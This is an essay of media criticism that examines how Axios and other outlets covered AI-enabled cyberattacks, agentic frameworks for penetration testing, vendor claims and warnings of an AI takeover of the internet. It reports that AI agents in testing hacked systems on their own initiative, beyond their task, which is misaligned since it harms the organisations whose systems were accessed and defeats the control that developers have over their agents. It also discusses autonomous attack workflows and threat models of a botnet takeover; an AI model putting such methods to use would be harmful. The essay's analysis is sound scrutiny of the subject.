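Axios attributed both claims clearly. "Days" and "hours" may describe different parts of the same episode, but the story did not explain how they fit together. A claim about speed needs a comparison with a human, but the one in the story was an estimate. Nobody had timed a human doing the same job, and readers couldn't tell who had made the estimate. OpenAI had promised a technical report in the coming weeks.

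The named sources mostly talked about what would happen next. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was the only one from either company involved. He said OpenAI had been hiring people to work on cyber defence, in a comment Axios took from *Fortune*. Andrew Rubin appeared again, warning that defences were not ready. Alexander Leslie of Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, said anyone waiting for the first criminal copycat was wasting time.

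In its "Yes, but" section, Axios noted that the safeguards had been off. This matters for judging OpenAI's public products but is less reassuring about attackers. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, called removing the safeguards from an open model "trivial". Frank Teruel of Arkose Labs expected hackers to spend the following months using agents to make their existing operations cheaper and faster, rather than trying new techniques. That is largely what happened in the autumn.

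### Accidents are different from crimes

The Hugging Face case was one of several. In *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*, Sabin (2026) reported on 3 October that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems during testing. Researchers at Transluce and Corridor had found further incidents involving government websites, including US and Canadian ones. AI companies and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had exceeded the limits of a test.

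These numbers are a poor measure of how many organisations the agents broke into. OpenAI said only that its agents "may have" accessed the systems, and many of the newly reported cases involved public websites and databases. Jack Cable of Corridor, who worked on the research, called the hacks "quite limited, quite rudimentary". The agents used stolen login details and exposed keys, as human hackers have done for decades.

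Cable was more worried about why the agents had hacked at all. One was looking for Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s and began testing for security flaws when it could not get them the normal way. Nobody had asked it to hack anything, and Cable found this "quite concerning." Sabin's story distinguished well between an agent that uses basic methods on its own initiative and one that uses advanced methods on request.

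Accidents in testing are the best evidence that agents can attack without direction, because no human chose the victim. They are poor evidence about crime, since nobody was trying to steal or extort anything. Criminal cases are better evidence of danger but usually weaker evidence of autonomy, because a human picks the victim and wants something from it. The Hugging Face break-in was real, but nobody used AI against the company on purpose, so it showed what the models could do rather than what attackers were doing. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found that existing law may give no clear answer on whether AI companies are liable.

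A little over two weeks after Axios ran a story on doomsday hacking threats, Sabin concluded that new attack technology did not change how companies should defend their networks. She linked to her sceptical story from September 2025.

### Artex and Cairn

A month later her tone was much less calm. In Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) of 3 November, she described security staff worn out by what the industry was calling "Black October". Troy Bettencourt of Palo Alto Networks told her that investigations one consultant could once have handled now needed five to 20 people. His account is evidence that the workload had grown, but it doesn't show how much of that work AI had caused. The same edition covered North Korean hackers' theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which they had prepared through tampered software and job interviews. Sabin did not connect that theft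 to AI.

Sabin (2026) described two free penetration-testing frameworks, Artex and Cairn, in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* on 18 November. In penetration testing, security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The user supplies a target and an objective, and a language model plans the attack, tries one step after another and changes course when something fails.

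The headline called the rise "terrifying", but Sabin wrote in the second sentence that AI-enabled hacking was "still in its infancy". Both may be fair, because something small can grow alarmingly fast. But none of the people she quoted used the word "terrifying", and they described an increase in attacks rather than a new kind of attack. The caveat did come early, at the start of the "Why it matters" paragraph, where even a hurried reader would probably see it.

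Sabin supported the story with three main figures. The first came from an FBI alert issued on 13 November, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). The second came from *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), a report by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research arm. The third came from *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) by the security company CrowdStrike, which uses the name Vapor Panda for a group of Chinese state-backed hackers.

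| Figure in Sabin's story | Source | What it measures | Organisations breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under three hours | FBI | Time from first targeting a victim to privileged access, in some Artex attacks | Not a count of victims |
| 25 operations against at least 19 organisations | Unit 42 | Attacks with Cairn in August and September | 10 |
| More than 200 organisations in 11 days | CrowdStrike | Vapor Panda's targets from 17 October | 9 confirmed, or about 140 including less certain cases |

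Sabin correctly wrote that CrowdStrike's 200 organisations were targets, but she did not say how many of the attacks had worked.

Mirko Zorz (2026) reported in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* that, in the Cairn attacks, the attackers got in or took data at 10 of the 19 organisations. They reached more than a million members' records at a US teachers' union. They had often typed little more than a web domain and a one-line goal, although for one target someone had already collected passwords and network addresses.

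The number of organisations Vapor Panda broke into is much less certain. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed the group had been active inside nine. But CrowdStrike also told Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, that it had moderate confidence that about 70% of the targets were either confirmed victims or showed signs of a successful break-in. That is about 140 organisations, and Kapko's headline presented all of them as compromised. Nine is the safer figure to use, though it probably misses some victims.

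The FBI's three-hour figure applied to "some intrusions". Sabin included that qualification when she cited the figure, but her opening sentence left it out, saying that the tools were breaching corporate networks "in a matter of hours". Attacks in a separate campaign against schools and universities took longer. Hackers using a similar framework needed three to four days after installing their agent to get control of the main administrator accounts, according to Zeljka Zorz's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

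Even official sources sometimes failed to distinguish clearly between organisations that were targeted and those that were breached. In one version of its alert, the FBI wrote that an attack on customers of ConnectWise, a software company, had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts. The version reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) has "attempted sign-ins" instead, a much weaker claim.

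### How much the agents did

CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of Vapor Panda's work, which are similar evidence to Cisco's chat logs. A human chose the targets, set the goals and stepped in at decision points, while the model decided which commands to run. Anthropic had described a similar division of labour a year earlier, but with far fewer targets. Sabin's statement that agents could work "without constant human supervision" was therefore accurate, and more careful than the phrase "fully automated" used in November 2025.

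CrowdStrike also compared Artex's speed with that of human hackers, a comparison missing from most earlier claims about speed. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that hackers typing by hand had typically managed up to 40 commands an hour, while Artex could exceed 1,500. That is more than 37 times as many, although an agent that tries everything will also waste many commands. Meyers said that only the speed and scale of the attacks were new.

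Cost was no longer much of an obstacle, at least for this group. In a single break-in, Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times the budget that had seemed large in April. The agents ran mostly on DeepSeek models. Sabin also reported Amazon's finding that other hackers were using Artex to steal access to AI models, which they then used for more attacks at someone else's expense. Walton's point that hackers preferred Claude and ChatGPT no longer held for users of these frameworks, who most often chose Chinese models, according to the FBI.

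It is less clear that attackers no longer needed skill. The FBI wrote that Artex let people with minimal expertise run complex attacks on many targets at once. Although novices had struggled in Cisco's logs, Artex came out only in July, and a ready-made framework supplies much of what they lacked. But Artex's best-documented users were Chinese spies, not beginners.

Sabin's sources disagreed less than usual. John Hultquist of Google's threat intelligence group told her that the agents produced a lot of suspicious activity, which could make them easier to detect, but that thieves might not care if they could take what they wanted before anyone stopped them. The FBI made much the same point. Hultquist also said that some incident-response firms were turning away work, and Sam Rubin of Palo Alto Networks told her there were more active attacks than ever. Sabin gave both men's job titles but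 didn't mention that their employers sell incident-response services.

Her "Reality check" addressed a different risk of exaggeration. Microsoft, Apple, Chase, United Airlines, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency had all reported outages in the previous week, and she warned that such failures could happen without clear evidence of AI-assisted hacking. She also wrote that AI did not seem to be involved in an attack that had infected about 178 major websites. Stanton (2026) likewise found in *What is ARTEX?* that officials had not linked the outages to Artex or to any cyberattack. Her warning was useful in a week when readers might easily have blamed AI for these incidents, but it did not help them judge how often Artex and Cairn succeeded.

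### A check from the UK government

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, published its own assessment, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, on 24 November. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and it named Artex as the framework receiving the most attention.

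Whitehouse (2026), the agency's technology chief, quoted the central finding in *CTO at NCSC Summary*. Attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and the agents' tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. But attackers could now work faster and more persistently at low cost. Unlike most of Sabin's sources, the NCSC does not profit from selling protection, so its agreement with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks on these points strengthens their case considerably.

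It disagrees with Sabin mainly about what defenders should do. She ended the 18 November story by saying that security teams might need to "fundamentally change their defenses", which is hard to square with her own conclusion six weeks earlier. The NCSC thought established good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. An agent can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years, so companies may have to apply the old measures much faster, which is demanding but does not require a new kind of defence.

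The NCSC predicted more than it had observed. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecast AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years. In early December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned about the progress of the most advanced models, rather than what attackers had so far done with cheaper ones.

On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) extended the November warning about Artex to "largely automated" attacks in general. The FBI said that since at least October, attackers had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. "Super intelligence" is an odd name for the AI involved. In the Artex systems described in the November alert, the most common models were DeepSeek's Flash models, which attackers liked partly because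 they were cheap.

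## Vendor claims, and how other reporters covered the same events

Most of the evidence in Sabin's stories came from companies with something to sell, and a cybersecurity reporter can't easily avoid them. Victims of a break-in rarely talk to the press, but they hire incident-response firms, which learn how the attackers got in. Security companies also collect data from the machines they protect, and AI companies can see what customers type into their models. Some of these companies give reporters their findings early, as IBM did with Axios in 2023 and OpenAI did in 2025.

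The companies that report on these threats also sell protection against them. Corporate threat research can be a sophisticated form of marketing, as Lawson (2026) argues in *The Day After 2*. A company can report truthfully and still publish only what makes its product look necessary. MIT's business school and the vendor Safe Security analysed more than 2,800 incidents. *Why 'AI-Powered' Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet*, an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, criticised their analysis because it might make AI seem a more powerful weapon than it was.

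Perceptions of AI threats affect a lot of cybersecurity spending. A KPMG survey cited in CyberScoop's *Policymakers grapple with fallout from Chinese AI-enabled hack* found that in late 2025, seven in ten businesses were already spending at least a tenth of their cybersecurity budgets on AI-related threats, though only 38% saw AI-powered attacks as a major challenge for the next two to three years.

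### Security products and the market for them

Sabin was less sceptical about products than about threats. In Axios' *Codebook* of 10 May 2024, written at the RSA Conference, the security industry's largest gathering, she said AI tools that fight cyberattacks without human intervention "could soon be a reality". As evidence, she cited four products that vendors had announced that week. By her description, only Deep Instinct's stopped attacks by itself. Trellix's gave human defenders details of a threat, Protect AI's was a database of vulnerabilities, and CalypsoAI's let customers build their own scanners for chatbots.

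She covered the conference again in March 2026, by which time it was called RSAC. Axios' *Cybersecurity's new race*, published on 24 March, asked which startup would come to dominate AI security. She followed it three days later with Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2026). Here are the main claims from the three stories:

| Date | Claim | Who made it | Evidence or challenge in the story |
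|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Protect AI's database will defend against threats before the government's database lists them | Sabin, in her own voice | None |
| May 2024 | Deep Instinct's assistant predicts hackers' tactics and intercepts infected files | Sabin, in her own voice | None |
| 24 March 2026 | Half of all cybersecurity deals in 2025 involved AI-native startups | PitchBook, a market data company | PitchBook's own data, with no earlier year for comparison |
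| 24 March 2026 | The cybersecurity market "as we know it is dead" | Bipul Sinha, chief executive of Rubrik | An outside analyst complained of "a lot of marketing" in the industry |
| 27 March 2026 | There will be no "legacy companies" in six months | Jeetu Patel, president of Cisco | Cisco had released one product written entirely by AI |
| 27 March 2026 | 99% of the companies exhibiting "will die" | Dave DeWalt, head of the investment firm NightDragon | None |

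Nobody had independently tested any of the product claims. The two from 2024 are the most misleading because Sabin repeated the vendors' descriptions as fact, so readers may not know to discount them as coming from the seller. They can discount what Rubrik's chief executive says about the market, especially when the next sentence describes Rubrik's new product.

The 2024 story included a good caveat from Ashok Banerjee of Trellix, who said the industry was not ready to hand defence over to AI completely, because even a model that was right 99% of the time could do damage with the other 1%. At that rate, a system making 10,000 decisions a day would get 100 wrong. But Banerjee also worked for a vendor, and the 99% was only an illustration. Sabin gave no accuracy figure for any of the four products.

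In the 27 March story, Patel's forecast oddly appeared under "Reality check". Patel, the president of an old security company, predicted that AI would soon let such companies rewrite their products. DeWalt made his 99% estimate on a panel that Sabin moderated, as she told readers. The story's "Yes, but" was also DeWalt's prediction, that three to five companies would end up dominant. He may be right, but he invests in security startups, and Sabin quoted nobody who disagreed.

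On 20 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Code Security, which scans software for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes for a human to review, according to CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis*. Shares in security companies fell sharply. In her 24 February newsletter, Sabin wrote that analysts and executives "say this will just be temporary". She attributed the forecast, but executives whose companies have just lost value have an obvious reason to make it.

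George Kurtz, chief executive of CrowdStrike, said that Anthropic's tool found bugs in source code while his company detected attacks as they happened, according to American Banker's *Anthropic's AI tool sparks cybersecurity panic*. A company that uses Anthropic's tool still needs attack detection. Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* called the market's reaction both accurate and overreaching.

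The forecast turned out well. Privette (2026) reports in *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?* that thirteen of the largest listed security companies were up 64.4% for the year by 2 November, despite a selloff in April. The gain is good evidence that AI had not wiped out the industry, but it is not evidence that the industry's products work, since fear of AI-powered attacks could also push the shares up.

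Sabin came closest to reporting a product test that summer. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), which also led her newsletter of 30 June, compared the security startup Aisle with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on curl, a free data-transfer program used almost everywhere. Of 18 recently disclosed vulnerabilities in curl, Aisle had found six and Mythos one. The comparison used real flaws in real software, so it is much better evidence than a vendor's description of itself, but it wasn't a controlled test. To show that Aisle's system was better, the story would have needed to include how long each had searched and how many false alarms each had raised.

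### One report, two headlines

CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, often covered the same events as Axios. In February 2024 both reported Microsoft and OpenAI's findings on state hackers. Axios wrote in its headline that the hackers were "already using" chatbots, while CyberScoop's headline was *State-backed hackers are experimenting with OpenAI models*. "Experimenting" was closer to the findings, since Microsoft described the Russian group as exploring a new technology.

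Axios and CyberScoop both put the main caveat near the top. CyberScoop reported in its second paragraph that Microsoft had seen no notable attacks using the technology. It was more precise about phishing, which it attributed only to Iranian and North Korean hackers. It added that state hackers were probably also trying open models, which are harder to monitor, but it quoted no one from outside the two companies.

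By January 2025, it was common well beyond the security press to report that AI was making hackers faster. *Google's Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn't unlocked new attacks* (Lazzaro, 2025) made the point in its *Fortune* headline, which ended with the word "yet". The outlets agreed partly because their reporters relied on the same kind of source, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The *Fortune* story reported Google's own conclusion that AI let attackers "move faster and at higher volume", and CyberScoop had taken the phrase "productivity tool" from Microsoft.

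### "The era of AI hacking has arrived"

In August 2025, NBC News announced that the era of AI hacking had arrived. Sabin's story that month was more cautious and stressed how much experts disagreed, but unlike NBC's, it didn't cite actual use by hackers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Report claims 'the era of AI hacking has arrived'*, NBC reported that Russian hackers had put AI into malware used against Ukraine, to search victims' computers for sensitive files.

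NBC's reporting was also more moderate than its announcement. Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, told NBC that she had not seen anyone find "something novel" with AI. Tom's Hardware wrote that it was too early to declare an era of AI hacking, and pointed to the flood of false vulnerability reports from AI tools. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, estimated that about 20% of the reports he received in 2025 were AI "slop", and that only about 5% of all reports described genuine flaws. Aisle's six finds in curl less than a year later suggest that some AI tools had improved a great deal.

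"Era" can mean that many hackers use AI, which NBC had reasonable grounds to say, or that AI has changed what hackers can do, which NBC's source at Google denied. The two camps in Sabin's reporting were mostly arguing about the second claim.

### After Anthropic's report

Axios used a similar headline in November 2025, declaring the age of AI-powered cyberattacks "here" after Anthropic's report on Chinese spies. CyberScoop attributed the same idea to "some lawmakers and executives" in its subheading and added that other experts thought the tools still fell short. Its story came out a month after Axios's, in the week of a congressional hearing, so its reporter had more time to find critics.

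The critics gave technical reasons. Albert Ziegler of XBOW, a startup that uses AI to find vulnerabilities, said a single agent loses track of a long task, while several agents tend to get in each other's way. He compared a model asked for an exploit to a dog told to fetch a ball, which will bring back something and insist it's the ball. Axios's November story had not mentioned this problem.

These critics were not neutral either. Vendors can gain from calling a threat manageable, as well as from calling it grave, if they sell products that help manage it. Ziegler said models needed a lot of structure around them, and XBOW sells a system that provides it. Andy Piazza of Palo Alto Networks said most monitoring tools could easily detect AI-written malware, and his company sells monitoring tools.

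CyberScoop also reported that Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, told the hearing that the attack proved the concept and called for a ban on selling high-performance chips to China. Lawmakers asked why Anthropic had needed two weeks to identify the attackers. The company had also not explained how it detected the campaign or why it blamed China, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

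Sabin previewed the same hearing on 16 December, in the edition where she called fully autonomous attacks unavoidable but, further down, out of reach for now. Her position is close to CyberScoop's. The two differ mostly in how they ordered their points, since she opened with the forecast and CyberScoop put the disagreement in its subheading.

CyberScoop's coverage wasn't always calmer than Axios's. On 27 March 2026, while Sabin was writing about which security companies would survive, CyberScoop published *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026). One of the three leaders was Kevin Mandia, who by then had a new AI security company.

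### Could AI agents take over the internet?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower AI development. He warned that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. Tom's Hardware repeated the warning without a caveat in its headline, *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*.

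Sabin (2026) put the doubt in the headline too. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, published on 15 September, continued "Experts aren't so sure." Her "Yes, but" came straight after "Why it matters", and she then gave each side its own section. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel argued that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to do billions of dollars of damage. Numa Dhamani of iVerify replied that the internet is made up of so many different networks and technologies that taking over all of it would be nearly impossible. Both could be right, since an attack could be disastrous without reaching the whole internet.

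Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute made the most useful objection. An ordinary botnet costs little to run because it uses its victims' machines, but a swarm needs AI models and the computing power to run them. Attackers can either rent a commercial model and risk being cut off, or run an open one and pay for the computing. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The constraint may be weaker than he suggested, since by November some hackers were using Artex to steal access to AI models.

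CyberScoop covered the doomsday claims two days after Sabin, under a headline that went further than hers. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, quoted Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who said Amodei's was "not a credible warning". Martin objected that Amodei had not explained how the agents would break in, how the botnet would survive on the internet or how it would escape law enforcement. Without those details, readers had no way to check the forecast, though their absence doesn't prove that such a botnet is impossible. Greg Notch of the security company Expel made much the same complaint to Sabin.

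Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne had a broader objection. He thought the recent break-ins by AI agents deserved serious attention, but that people were using them as "an excuse" for arguments about AI doom. In his account, those arguments go from AI hacking everything to controlling everything to killing everyone. He is right that each step needs its own evidence, because breaking into a company's servers does not give an agent control of the company, let alone of a country.

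Johnson had the more independent sources. Everyone Sabin quoted for or against Amodei worked for a company or institute that sells security products or training, while Johnson also quoted Martin and Matt Tait, both former British officials. But Sabin gave the other side a better hearing. The only person in Johnson's story who argued for the danger was a former Anthropic employee, who claimed that a model would copy itself to thousands of computers. In the next paragraph, Tait replied that Anthropic's best models could run only on what amount to supercomputers. His reply is strong for those models but much weaker for the smaller open models that attackers used that autumn.

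Ortutay (2026) covered the same warning for the Associated Press in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. She mentioned in her third paragraph that the agents in recent incidents had been working towards goals that humans had set. Experts' disagreement with the warning appeared in only two of the four reporters' headlines, Sabin's and Johnson's.

### Sabin and her colleagues

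Some of Axios' most alarming AI coverage came from writers other than Sabin. In a *Behind the Curtain* column on 29 March 2026, Jim VandeHei, the company's chief executive, described Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model in his own words as "a hacker's dream weapon". His sources were unnamed officials and an unpublished Anthropic blog post obtained by *Fortune*. The column had no "Yes, but" or "Reality check" section, and it invited chief executives to sign up for his new newsletter.

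The column also said Chinese hackers had used AI agents to "autonomously hack roughly 30 global targets". That overstated the attackers' success and the agents' independence.

Sabin's story on Mythos's early users came out three weeks later and was much more measured. She had the advantage of writing after some companies had tried the model. Judging by the AI Security Institute's tests, VandeHei was partly right. But hackers couldn't get this "dream weapon" in the usual way, because Anthropic had given access to only a little over 40 organisations. Axios reported on 21 April that even the US government's cybersecurity agency was not among them.

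There was a similar contrast in September. Sabin's colleague Scribner (2026) published *Here's how AI could kill us all* six days before Sabin's sceptical story about the botnet. In November, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* that AI's boosters and critics agreed that cyber disruptions would become "a way of life".

Sabin also used alarming language at times. She called AI attacks "a ticking time bomb" five months before VandeHei's column. Sabin (2026) described a "barrage of AI-enabled cyberattacks" in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*, though she also mentioned that false alarms were adding to defenders' work.

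### When a scenario becomes evidence

Sean Lawson, who writes the newsletter AI with Footnotes, criticized such coverage more generally in October 2026, arguing that news media treat disaster scenarios as evidence of a threat. In Lawson's account, serious people imagine a catastrophe, reporters write that they are worried, and readers take the worry as a reason to believe in the catastrophe, without anyone having to show that it is likely.

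Lawson cited a 1996 study by the research organisation RAND that imagined Iran launching devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Thirty years later the United States was at war with Iran, and he wrote that cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. He also listed several other failed scenarios from the same three decades.

He was responding to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, a story by Sabin's colleague Maria Curi (2026). She reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were preparing for the political reaction to a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, and that many insiders expected one within six to 12 months. Curi included some contrary evidence, such as OpenAI's statement that it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable. She also cited a real case in which a hacker with AI tools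 stole data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, though stealing data is very different from shutting off power and water.

Curi's story links to Sabin's work twice. The words "catastrophic AI event" link to Sabin's February edition about imagined attacks, and "is inevitable" links to her September story, in which most of the experts doubted Amodei's prediction. A reader who didn't click would take both links as support. This is close to what Lawson described, and Sabin had no obvious part in it.

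His argument also fits part of the February edition. The news Sabin reported under "Driving the news" was that executives and officials had "quietly talked about their fears" of an AI-enabled attack. She also stated in her own voice that AI "can turn manageable intrusions into large-scale crises", but gave no example of this happening. The rest fits less well, because she presented most of it as conjecture and included Jen Easterly's doubts. She also did not suggest that the public would panic or that only a disaster would make Congress act, both of which are part of the script Lawson criticised.

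The best defence of the edition is that planning needs scenarios, a point Lawson himself accepts. A hospital that wants to know whether it could treat patients without its computers has to imagine losing them, and the exercise is useful whatever the cause. Ortutay noted that in 2024 a faulty update from a security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world with no attacker involved. Lee, one of Sabin's sceptics about the botnet, similarly argued in *Secure What Is Already Here* (Lee, 2026) that the doom scenarios deserved an investigation. A scenario can be worth rehearsing even if it is unlikely, but that doesn't justify the "will" in Sabin's headline.

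Later events also bore out some of what her sources had said. They tended to think an accident was at least as likely as a deliberate attack, and five months later OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face by accident. Lior Div of the security company 7AI had predicted a swarm of agents, probably working for a government, that would adapt as it went. Vapor Panda's use of Artex in October came fairly close. But Sabin had printed the views of seven experts and 14 readers, so a few guesses were likely to look right. Nothing like Leon Panetta's "several nuclear bombs" had happened by early December. The prediction that held up best was the one Sabin drew from her readers' emails, that tactics wouldn't change much but AI would "supercharge them".
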